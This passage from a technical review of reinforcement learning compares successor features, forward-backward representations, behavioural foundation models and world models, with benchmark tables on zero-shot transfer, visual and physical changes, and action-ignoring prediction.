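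In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) prove that learning successor features can be equivalent to learning values directly, as model-free methods do. Linear temporal-difference learning and linear successor-feature learning produce identical values after every update if the reward and the successor features are both linear in the same features and the two learners start from matching estimates. Under these conditions, learning successor features brings no gain on a single task.

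Lehnert and Littman use successor features to learn a latent state representation, training it so that a linear function of the latent state can predict each action's successor features. When these predictions are exact, they correspond one-to-one with a linear model of the next latent state. If the latent state also predicts immediate rewards, the agent can predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions, as it could with a world model.

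To test what such a representation transfers, they compressed a 100-cell grid to 50 latent states or dimensions and reused the compression in a second grid with different transitions and rewards. A representation trained to predict the optimal values of the first task tended to merge distant cells with similar values. These cells needed different actions in the second task, and the agent almost never found a good policy. The representation trained with successor features grouped neighbouring cells, and the agent using it often found a near-optimal policy from less data than a tabular model-based agent needed. The grouping of states transferred, but the agent still had to learn from data in the second grid.

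### One representation for many rewards

With plain successor features, somebody has to choose the features and decide which policies to store. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn both from transitions without rewards. Their method, the forward-backward (FB) representation, has four steps:

1. Define the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′, a′) as the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a′ in state s′ after starting with action a in state s. For any reward r, the action-value Q^π(s, a) is the sum of M^π(s, a, s′, a′) r(s′, a′) over all states and actions.
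2. Label each policy with a vector z of d numbers. Train two networks, F and B, so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) approximates the successor measure of policy π_z, divided by how often (s′, a′) occurs in the data. F describes the future of a state and action, and B describes how to reach one.
3. Let π_z be the policy that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
4. When a reward r arrives, compute z_r as the average of r(s, a) B(s, a) over the training data, and follow π_{z_r}.

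The last step works because of how the policies are defined. By steps 1 and 2, the value of any policy π_z under reward r is F(s, a, z) · z_r. When z = z_r, the policy maximizes this value, so it is greedy with respect to its own value function and therefore optimal. If F · B is wrong by at most ε on average, the policy's loss is at most 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ), where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward.

An agent can compute z_r without search. To reach a known target, it sets z_r to B at the target. To avoid certain places on the way, it also subtracts a multiple of B at those places from z_r.

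Because z contains only d numbers, many rewards have the same z, and the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. A small d also makes nearby places harder to tell apart. In a simple maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. With larger d, it matched agents trained specifically to reach goals, on a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man. It could also go to the nearer of two targets, which those agents could not do without further training. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the character's position, which makes learning easier but limits the agent to rewards that depend on position.

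### Zero-shot tests on fixed datasets

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compared FB with successor features built using ten feature-learning methods. They used 13 tasks, in a maze and with three simulated bodies, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. The methods learned without rewards from three datasets collected by different exploration algorithms. For most tasks, the researchers then supplied 10,000 states labeled with their rewards, and the agents acted without further training or planning.

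The reference was TD3, a standard model-free algorithm, trained on the same data with the rewards included. FB reached 81 per cent of TD3's score on average, and 85 per cent on FB's best dataset. Laplacian features, which are smooth functions over the graph of possible transitions, reached 74 per cent. The other features were unreliable, including those from a network trained to predict the next state.

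A good description of the state can be a bad set of features. In the maze, the agent's x and y coordinates describe its position perfectly, but a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere is not a weighted sum of x and y, so successor features built on the coordinates could not solve the task. The right set of features can still be small. On a ring of n cells where the agent moves left or right, it can reach any cell optimally with just two features, the sine and cosine of its angle.

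Touati and colleagues also explain why a few features may describe the long-run future better than the next step. A robot's state barely changes in one step, so the one-step transition matrix is close to the identity matrix, which no small set of features can approximate well. Over many steps, the starting point matters less and broad patterns dominate.

The percentages only measure performance relative to a reference agent. On one dataset, TD3 did badly on all the Quadruped tasks, so an agent could match it there and still do badly. Plan2Explore's zero-shot score was also 81 per cent, but relative to an agent that collected its own data using the task reward, which is a much harder standard than TD3 trained on a fixed dataset. All the environments were deterministic. Touati and colleagues also caution that their methods can't handle tasks that differ too much from the behaviour in the data.

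### Can one representation cover every reward?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation needs a dimension d at least as large as the number of state-action pairs, so no finite d is enough when states are continuous. They also show that for any d below that number, the error in the optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

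The other problem is that F defines the policies, and the policies determine the successor measures that F has to predict, so each update changes the target. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason, which leaves open whether FB converges. In an environment with only three states and three actions, FB's predictions of the successor measure (relative to the data distribution) still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

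Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data, then improves that policy once for each new reward. In the three-state environment, its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. However, this successor measure is an easier target to learn, and a single improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy.

Zheng and colleagues then implemented one-step FB and several earlier methods from scratch, because published results on the same benchmarks disagreed. One of these methods was HILP, which Sobal and colleagues had also tested. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains that HILP pretrains in two stages, first learning a latent space and then a policy for moving in any direction z within it. The reward for one step is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where φ(s) is the embedding of state s in that space, so the policy's value is a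 product of successor features and z. To reach a goal, the agent sets z to the direction from the current state's embedding to the goal's embedding.

The comparison also included ICVF, which, like HILP, learns a measure of distance to goals, and TD-JEPA, which predicts the long-run future in a latent space. These are some of the average scores without further training, on scales that differ between rows.

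| Tasks | TD-JEPA | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 316 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 185 | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 461 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Ant in a large maze | 14 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Moving a cube | 8 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |

No method was best on every task. HILP led on the last two tasks, which require the agent to reach a goal, and one-step FB led on Cheetah and Quadruped. FB and one-step FB almost completely failed to move the cube. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a goal reward gives their method too little information because z then depends on B at a single point, whereas HILP and ICVF explicitly learn distances to goals. They report one-step FB's average gain over FB as 24 per cent in one place and a factor of 1.4 in another. Much of the gain comes from Quadruped and the Jaco robot arm.

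A world model's training loss can also be used to learn the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains an encoder to predict the next latent state, then builds successor features on the result. The features collapse and the zero-shot policies perform poorly unless training includes a simple penalty that keeps the features close to orthogonal. With the penalty, they are competitive with features from more complicated methods that estimate successor measures. One-step prediction can therefore be enough to learn the features, though the agent must still learn their long-run sums afterwards.

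### Humanoid robots and motion capture

Researchers now call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model that can produce near-optimal policies for any reward in a given dynamical system, with little or no extra computation. The definition fixes the dynamics, so a behavioural foundation model for one robot does not have to work on another. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists other uses, including imitation from a few demonstrations and rapid fine-tuning on new tasks.

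Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a behavioral foundation model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 24 rigid parts. The body is unstable, and an agent exploring without guidance is unlikely to discover much useful movement. Forward-backward (FB) learning also tends to collapse to a few policies when its data have poor coverage, and these policies do badly on the tasks people care about.

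Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added a large collection of motion-capture recordings, which contain human poses but no actions. They computed a vector z for each recording by averaging B over its states. They then trained a discriminator network to distinguish the states in the recordings from those that the agent's policies reached with the same z. During training in the simulator, the policies received a bonus for reaching states that the discriminator classified as recorded. This pushed them towards human-like movement while FB continued to prepare them for new rewards.

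After training, Meta Motivo could follow a recorded motion, reach a given pose or maximize a new reward without further learning. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it was competitive with methods trained for individual tasks. However, it depends heavily on the recordings of human movement used in training, which steer its learning towards useful behaviours. The recordings would presumably help less with a reward for a movement that people never make.

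*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied FB to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, which also tracked motions, reached poses and responded to new rewards without retraining. A real robot never behaves exactly like its simulation, which is a problem for a method that assumes fixed dynamics. The researchers partly addressed this by varying the simulated physics during training and using the history of observations. They also shaped the rewards by hand, which built some assumptions about what the robot should do into the training.

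### Successor features against planners

Few studies compare these methods directly with planning in a learned model. In the tests by Sobal and colleagues, HILP beat a planner in a fixed layout with good data, but the planner did much better in new mazes after training on only a few. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo outperformed the model-based baselines in their humanoid tests, where the body and the physics stayed the same. These results make sense because successor features do well when only the reward changes and the data contain suitable behaviour, while a planner can work out a route that no stored policy takes.

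*ABI* (2026) learns a reward-free representation that can score short sequences of actions for a new task. An existing policy proposes several sequences, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. As in decision-time planning, the agent compares possible futures before acting, but it predicts their long-run features directly instead of simulating each step.

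## What happens when the appearance or the physics changes?

In agents that learn from images, a change in appearance mainly affects the world model's encoder, while a change in physics mainly affects its predictor. If somebody repaints the floor of the four-by-four grid, every step still leads where it did before, so the transition model stays correct. But a robot that relies on a camera may mistake its cell for another and look up the wrong predictions. On a wet floor, the robot still identifies its cell correctly but mispredicts where each step will take it.

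### New colours and shapes in Push-T

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that can change one property of a simulated environment at a time, and uses it to test three planners on the block-pushing task Push-T. LeWorldModel and PLDM train their own encoders, while DINO-WM learns to predict the features of DINOv2, an existing image encoder that it leaves unchanged.

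In each test, the start and goal came from the same recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart, and the agent had 50 steps to reach the goal. The planners executed all 25 steps of a plan before making a new one, so they had little chance to correct a bad plan.

On trajectories recorded by an expert, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, DINO-WM in 92 and PLDM in 78. GCBC, which imitates the expert, succeeded in 75. TD-MPC2, which normally collects its own data, managed only 12, and Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike those in the dataset. When the starts and goals came from random movements instead, the three planners did much worse, although nothing about the scene had changed. The visual tests begin from this lower baseline:

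| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWorldModel and PLDM failed almost every time when the background colour changed, even though the colour has no effect on how the block moves. What they had learned about pushing was still true, but they couldn't apply it to the unfamiliar images. The changes of size and shape are harder to interpret because they also alter where the agent touches the block. DINO-WM's success rate dropped little when the agent or the block changed colour, but it was already low. The success rates for the changed scenes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests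 about 50 attempts each, so differences of a few points mean little.

LeWorldModel performed well when the background was close to the original white or was green, the colour that marks the block's target position. It failed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues infer that the model relied on particular colour contrasts and had not learned the geometry of the task.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction error explains which plans fail. They recorded the errors of LeWorldModel and PLDM on 256 trajectories in each of four conditions, ranging from the expert's training data to random movements with every visual property changed. The errors grew as the conditions became less familiar, but within each condition, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures and that the size of the prediction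 error matters less. But an average over a whole trajectory can hide a single mistake that ruins the plan, such as predicting that the agent touches the block when it misses. The overlap shows that average error is a poor guide to success, but accuracy at the decisive moments may still matter a great deal.

The tests with changed scenes include only planners, so they can't show whether a model-free policy would have been less fragile.

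### Robots that predict video

Research on robot arms does compare the two approaches. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text, and learns to output robot actions. A world action model (WAM) starts from a network trained to generate video, and learns to predict future images as well as actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, write the difference as follows, where h is what the robot has observed, a is its action, and p and g are learned distributions:

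- VLA: p(a_t | h_t)
- WAM, joint prediction: p(h_{t+1}, a_t | h_t)
- WAM, prediction first: p(h_{t+1} | h_t) · g(a_t | h_t, h_{t+1})

In the last form, the model predicts what should happen next and then infers which action would cause it. None of these formulas takes a proposed action as input, so a WAM used this way does not compare the consequences of several actions as a planner would, and is closer to an imitation policy that also predicts video.

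Zhang and colleagues used two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus, which has one arm, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which has two. Both change the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise, and the clutter on the table. None of these changes affects the physics. Some of the success rates were:

| Agent | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | All seven changes |
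|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO-Plus** | | | | | |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| X-VLA (VLA) | 98.1% | 23.4% | 89.7% | 62.7% | 71.4% |
| VLA-JEPA (hybrid) | 97.2% | 64.2% | 67.7% | 65.8% | 77.9% |
| GE-Act (WAM) | 94.4% | 60.7% | 77.0% | 90.9% | 80.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 98.5% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 92.7% | 82.2% |
| **RoboTwin 2.0-Plus** | | | | | |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 45.6% | 27.6% | 64.9% | 58.6% |
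| X-VLA (VLA) | 65.6% | 23.2% | 65.2% | 49.7% | 53.1% |
| MOTUS (hybrid) | 87.0% | 21.6% | 85.0% | 43.1% | 71.5% |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 92.1% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 80.9% | 74.2% |

The WAMs handled noise and lighting changes well. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to Cosmos-Policy's input, the model predicted clean images of the moving arm. Some unusual backgrounds led to distorted predictions. Most agents of both kinds performed worse with a new camera angle, probably because it changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room.

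LingBot-VA has the highest score on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, but it was also the best agent before anything changed. It kept 81 per cent of its original success rate, the same proportion as X-VLA and slightly less than MOTUS. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 came first. A table in *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at only 69.5 per cent on that benchmark, so the ranking of π0.5 and LingBot-VA reverses between the two benchmarks.

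It is hard to attribute any of these scores to video prediction because the models were trained on different data. π0.5 learned from a wide range of robot and web data, while the WAMs were built on video networks already trained on enormous collections of footage. Zhang and colleagues argue that a WAM learns how things move from this footage, so it needs less robot data afterwards. The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that broad data of any kind makes an agent robust. A fair test would be to train two agents with the same network on the same footage and robot data, with only one of them learning to predict future images.

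Even the same agent can get very different scores. An earlier VLA, π0, scored 53.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus in published results and 69.4 per cent when Zhang and colleagues ran another implementation. When the camera changed, the scores were 13.8 and 61.0 per cent. Both gaps are larger than the gap between the best VLA and the best WAM in the comparison.

Later results are just as mixed. The WAM in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, but its score ranged from 96.2 per cent with new starting poses to 60.9 with new camera angles. The WAM in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 94.1 per cent on camera changes but doing less well on starting poses and backgrounds. The two WAMs tested in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) also differed substantially from each other. Knowing that an agent is a WAM is therefore little help in predicting which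 changes it will handle well.

The training examples can matter far more. The WAM in *ZimaBlue* (2026) succeeded in 58.1 per cent of tests with a changed camera when it had trained only on the standard scenes, and in 95.4 per cent after training on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. The second figure does not measure zero-shot generalization to camera changes.

*OpenWAM* (2026) concludes that WAMs fit their training conditions better and VLAs generalize better outside them, although enough varied data can make up for either weakness. In contrast, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, by the developers of DreamZero, reports that this WAM generalized more than twice as well as leading VLAs on real robots. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their comparison, partly because retraining it for the benchmarks would have cost too much. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) examined behaviour as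 well as scores and found that WAMs often made more progress with the target object and disturbed other objects less. It calls this evidence associative, so the cause may again be something other than prediction.

WAMs are also slow. On the same device, π0.5 needed 63 milliseconds to produce a batch of actions, Cosmos-Policy needed 390, and LingBot-VA needed 5,230 with its RoboTwin settings.

### A heavier cart

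When the physics changes, the agent may see the scene perfectly and still predict the wrong result. Suppose a model has learned to control a 1-kilogram cart on a frictionless track. A push of 10 newtons for a tenth of a second adds 1 metre per second to the cart's speed. If the cart weighs 2 kilograms, the same push adds only 0.5. The model receives the same position, speed and force in both cases, so it can't predict both results correctly. Training on equal numbers of light and heavy carts doesn't solve the problem, because a model that minimizes squared error would predict an increase of 0.75, which is wrong for both.

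The agent can work out the mass from its last push, by multiplying the force by the time and dividing by the change in speed. Friction makes this harder. For a cart that is already moving in the direction of the push, the change in speed is

Δv = (F/m − μg) Δt

where F is the force, m the mass, μ the coefficient of friction, g the acceleration due to gravity and Δt the duration of the push. One push can't determine both m and μ. If 10 newtons adds 0.8 metres per second and 20 newtons adds 1.8, the mass must be 1 kilogram and μ about 0.2. But an agent that has only ever pushed with 10 newtons can't distinguish this cart from a 1.25-kilogram cart without friction, for which the stronger push would add 1.6. Recent experience reveals the physics only to the extent that the agent's actions have tested it.

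### Inferring the physics from recent experience

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that even a small change in the mass of the pole spoiled an ordinary model's predictions in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Poor predictions then led to poor plans. Their solution is to give the model a summary of the current physics, which a separate network, the context encoder, computes from the last K transitions:

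z_t = g(the last K state changes and actions)

Here g is the context encoder. A forward model f uses z_t to predict the next state, and a backward model b uses it to recover the previous state. All three networks train together to minimize

L = −(1/M) Σ_i [ log f(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z_t) + β log b(s_i | s_{i+1}, a_i, z_t) ]

averaged over the training data, where the sum runs over the next M transitions and β sets the weight of the backward term. The same z_t has to help with all M predictions, which encourages the encoder to record things that stay fixed for a while, such as a mass. The backward term gives it a second reason to capture the physics and makes it less likely to specialize in the forward predictions it has already practised. The agent chooses its actions by MPC with f, so it can adjust its plan as soon as z_t changes.

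Lee and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a pendulum and several simulated robots, varying masses, lengths and damping, or disabling one of a robot's joints. They drew these properties from a fixed range during training, then tested the agents on "moderate" values just outside that range and "extreme" values farther away. The context encoder greatly reduced the drop in performance between training and test. It did better than an ensemble of ordinary models and models that adapt by updating their weights or their memory during the test.

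Lee and colleagues do not expect the method to work for arbitrary physics. It assumes that similar physical properties produce similar behaviour, so there is more reason to trust it near the training range than far outside it. They also gave the planners the reward function, so the tests isolate the effect of changed dynamics.

A model-free agent can use the same information. When Lee and colleagues added z_t to the input of a PPO policy, the policy generalized better than policies that learned a context by other methods. Learning to predict the dynamics helped even without planning, because it trained the encoder to identify the physics of the agent's current environment.

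### Telling Dreamer about gravity

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler case in which the agent is told the physical properties. This is realistic for a property like load, which a robot can weigh, but less so for friction, which it can seldom measure in advance.

One study compared three versions of DreamerV3. The first received no information about the physics and had to infer what it could from its observations. In CartPole, a single image shows the length of the pole, but gravity has to be inferred from motion. The second version received these physical properties as part of each observation. But Dreamer has no observations during an imagined rollout, so this version must keep the value of gravity in its latent state throughout. If the latent state loses that value, the policy trains on rollouts with the wrong physics.

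The third version, the contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), supplies the properties c at every imagined step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c)

In this formula, h is Dreamer's memory, and z is now the random part of its latent state. The decoder, the reward predictor, the actor and the critic also receive c, so the latent state doesn't have to store c.

Prasanna and colleagues varied gravity and pole length in CartPole, and gravity and actuator strength in a simulated walker. They tested the agents on values inside and outside the training ranges, and report that the cRSSM improved zero-shot generalization on both tasks. The model could also start from a real situation and predict how it would continue under different gravity. These rollouts suggested that the model had separated the physics from the rest of the state and could extrapolate to unseen values, though this evidence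 is qualitative. Someone still had to give the agent the correct value of c.

### When errors in the latent state help

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to errors without telling it what has changed. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, analyzed how errors in the encoder affect agents like Dreamer. They describe the model as a system that changes continuously and contains random noise:

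dx = (g + εσ) dt + (ḡ + εσ̄) dB

Here x is the state of the whole model, g is its average direction of change, ḡ is the strength of its own randomness, and dB is the random noise. The encoder's error has size ε, with a systematic part (drift) σ and a random part σ̄.

A version with a single variable shows why the two parts have different effects. If an error e shifts the latent state x, the training loss L becomes approximately

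L(x + e) ≈ L(x) + L′(x) e + ½ L″(x) e²

If e is zero on average, the middle term averages out, and the error adds half the curvature L″ times the variance of e to the loss. With a variance of 0.01, this adds 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 where it is 1. The error therefore acts as a regularizer that steers training toward flat regions, where small disturbances do little harm and which earlier studies had linked to robustness. If e has a consistent bias, the middle term remains and can push training in the wrong direction.

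Fang and colleagues prove a general form of this result for small errors. The regularizing term is guaranteed to be positive only if the loss is convex (curved upwards everywhere), which is rarely true for neural networks.

A penalty λ‖J‖, added to the loss of the dynamics model, is meant to limit the harm from biased errors. J is the model's Jacobian, the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each input. A model with a small Jacobian passes on less of any error in its input, although too strong a penalty would also make it insensitive to differences that matter.

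They trained agents under normal gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and tested them under weaker gravity. The average returns were:

| Gravity | Walker, standard | Walker, with penalty | Quadruped, standard | Quadruped, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 967 | 967 | 968 | 972 |
| 6 | 750 | 906 | 875 | 753 |
| 4 | 663 | 755 | 519 | 543 |
| 2 | 381 | 679 | 329 | 401 |

The penalty helped in five of the six changed conditions and hurt Quadruped at a gravity of 6. Even with the penalty, both robots lost a large part of their return under the weakest gravity. They had trained under only one gravity value, so nothing in training required their models to detect a different one. The penalty also helped with noisy and rotated images, but Walker scored only 226 with it and 198 without it when the image was rotated by 30 degrees.

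There is less evidence that errors in the latent state are useful in practice. Fang and colleagues point out that agents trained with medium-sized batches were more robust than those trained with small or large ones, and they compare the noise from small batches to encoder error. This is only an analogy, because batch size also affects training in other ways. In a more direct test, they added errors to the encoder during training. With errors that averaged zero, the standard Walker agent scored 43 after 600,000 steps, while the agent with the penalty scored 966. With biased errors, the scores were 495 and 912. The unbiased errors harmed the standard agent more than the biased ones did, probably because they were much too large for the theorem to apply.

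## Are world models accurate for behaviour unlike that in their training data?

A world model can fail even when the layout, reward, appearance and physics stay the same. Its training data record the actions of a particular policy, such as a human expert, a script or an earlier version of the agent. To compare alternatives, a planner needs the model to predict the results of actions that this policy rarely or never took.

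### How a model learns to ignore the action

Suppose the robot on the four-by-four grid learned its model from data in which an expert always moves east from the starting cell. The starting cell alone is then enough to predict that the robot will next be one cell to the east. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly without using its action input, and so without learning what each action does in that cell.

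*AnyGoal* gives the general derivation. If a policy π collects the data, the probability that state s′ follows state s is

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

where T is the true transition function. The sum runs over all actions, so the result depends only on s. When π takes a single action π(s) in each state, the sum reduces to T(s′ | s, π(s)), and a model that predicts this whatever action it receives fits the training data as well as the true dynamics do. It is wrong wherever another action would lead somewhere else, but the data contain no examples of that. This is action-ignoring prediction.

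A little variety in the expert's actions only weakly penalizes a model for ignoring the action during training, even though this error matters a great deal in planning. Suppose the expert goes east 98 times in 100 and north the other two. A model that ignores the action does best by predicting the eastern cell with a probability of 98 per cent and the northern cell with 2 per cent. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its loss is 0.14 bits per step higher than that of a model that uses the action correctly. If a planner then evaluates east and north equally often, the same predictions raise the loss by 2.8 bits per step.

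*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that training cannot eliminate the error of a predictor that ignores the candidate action. When two equally likely actions lead to different cells, this error is at least 1 bit.

Tasks that demand precision make the problem worse. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) notes that if small deviations ruin a task, expert demonstrations have to be nearly deterministic. A video model trained on them can show the robot succeeding whatever command the model is given. Hansen and Wang (2026) list this as one of three types of hallucination in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. Predicting encodings instead of images doesn't remove the problem, because a joint-embedding loss can also have solutions that don't depend on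 the action (*UWM-JEPA*, 2026).

### Familiar parts in new combinations

*AnyGoal* tests models on eight variants of four standard tasks, with new goals but the same physics.

| Training task | Free-space variant | Contact-rich variants |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target in the other room | TR-Route: follow a bent route through a waypoint | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a fixed position | Avoid-T: go to a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the target to form a plus. Anti-goal: push the block away from the target |
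| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and move it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

A variant qualifies only if each factor, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action, is familiar on its own. The factor's values must fall within the range of the training data, and at least 95 per cent of them must pass each of two tests for unusual values, with thresholds that 99 per cent of the training values pass. Every factor met these criteria. A separate test uses the action and the whole state together to estimate how much of each variant falls outside the combinations that are common in the training data.

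The researchers trained each model only on the original task and measured its prediction error and its success in planning. The planner used the cross-entropy method to find a 25-step sequence, executed all of it, and then had time to plan once more.

Three of the models received the true positions and angles, so they did not have to infer these from images. The first two are transformers. AdaLN uses the action to adjust each layer of the network, while the second takes the action as part of its input. The third, Toy-DriftWorld, is a small generative model. The error columns show error over five steps as a multiple of that on the original task.

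| Task | AdaLN, success | Action as input, success | Toy-DriftWorld, success | AdaLN, error | Action as input, error | Toy-DriftWorld, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 100% | 99% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TR-Route | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| **Push-T** | 93% | 92% | 89% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid-T | 100% | 99% | 99% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Stack-T | 71% | 67% | 54% | 476 | 116 | 70 |
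| Anti-goal | 81% | 81% | 76% | 52 | 13 | 20 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 74% | 71% | 71% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid-Peg | 92% | 89% | 81% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Extract-Peg | 17% | 25% | 19% | 54 | 20 | 3.6 |
| **Cube** | 30% | 21% | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube-Hop | 95% | 58% | 79% | 14 | 30 | 0.06 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 19% | 11% | 19% | 940 | 1,026 | 0.6 |

Planning worked as well or better in every free-space variant and got worse in every contact-rich one. The improvements probably occurred because reaching a point is easier than moving an object. The models' errors are more informative than the planning results. In the contact-rich variants, these errors mostly grew by one to three orders of magnitude, even though the models had the true state.

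Two results in the Cube rows look odd. In Cube-Hop, two models predicted much less accurately than on the original Cube task but planned far better. *AnyGoal* suggests that a planner can tolerate errors in free space because many routes reach the goal. In Cube-Diagonal, Toy-DriftWorld's error seems to have fallen, but the model had little accuracy to lose, since its error on the original task was already about 900 times AdaLN's.

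### What images add

The other five models learn from images. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM appeared in the colour tests above. The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) has LeWorldModel's architecture, but its training also requires it to recover the action from two successive latent states. DriftWorld generates future frames directly, and IRASim generates compressed video. Their planning success was:

| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
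|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% |
| TR-Route | 81% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 62% |
| **Push-T** | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% |
| Anti-goal | 57% | 51% | 42% | 14% | 5% |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| Avoid-Peg | 28% | 74% | 37% | 69% | 35% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% |
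| **Cube** | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% |
| Cube-Hop | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27% | 52% | 55% | 35% | 7% |

The contrast with models that received true states is clearest on Avoid-T, where those models succeeded almost every time while LeWorldModel and DINO-WM mostly failed. Both groups learned from the same kind of expert behaviour, so the expert's habits can't fully explain the failures. One likely cause is that new combinations of agent and block positions produce images unlike any in the training data, which the encoder can represent incorrectly. SMWM did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, which suggests that keeping information about the action in the latent state helps. But SMWM did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T, so this doesn't solve the problem in general.

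In TwoRoom, unfamiliar images can't be the cause, because only the agent's position changes and all the positions are familiar. All five models predicted 25 steps ahead more accurately on TR-Route than on the original task, and DriftWorld's error fell by 99 per cent. Yet LeWorldModel, DriftWorld and IRASim planned worse, while the success rates of SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100 per cent.

*AnyGoal* attributes this to how the models represent positions. The planner minimizes the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal in the model's representation space, which may not correspond to distance in the room. For example, if two images each show a small dot and the dots don't overlap, the pixel difference between the images is the same however far apart the dots are. A planner that compares images directly may therefore get little indication that it is approaching the goal.

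### Does the prediction change with the action?

*AnyGoal* also tests directly for action-ignoring prediction. In each training state, the researchers replaced the recorded action a with other actions a′ from a fixed set, typically nine covering different directions, and measured how much the model's internal representation φ changed:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

In this test, LeWorldModel was less sensitive to the action where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, such as on the way to the gap in TwoRoom or during the approach to the block in Push-T. The derivation predicts this, but low sensitivity is not always a mistake. When the agent is against a wall, for instance, several actions have the same result. Comparing the model's sensitivity with the simulator's in the same states would show when it is a mistake.

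### When new combinations should work

*AnyGoal* gives a sufficient condition for success, based on the kind of local structure that MoCoDA used. Divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within a regime r, suppose that the next value of each state factor z_k depends on only a few inputs u_k:

z_k(t+1) = T_{k,r}(u_k(t))

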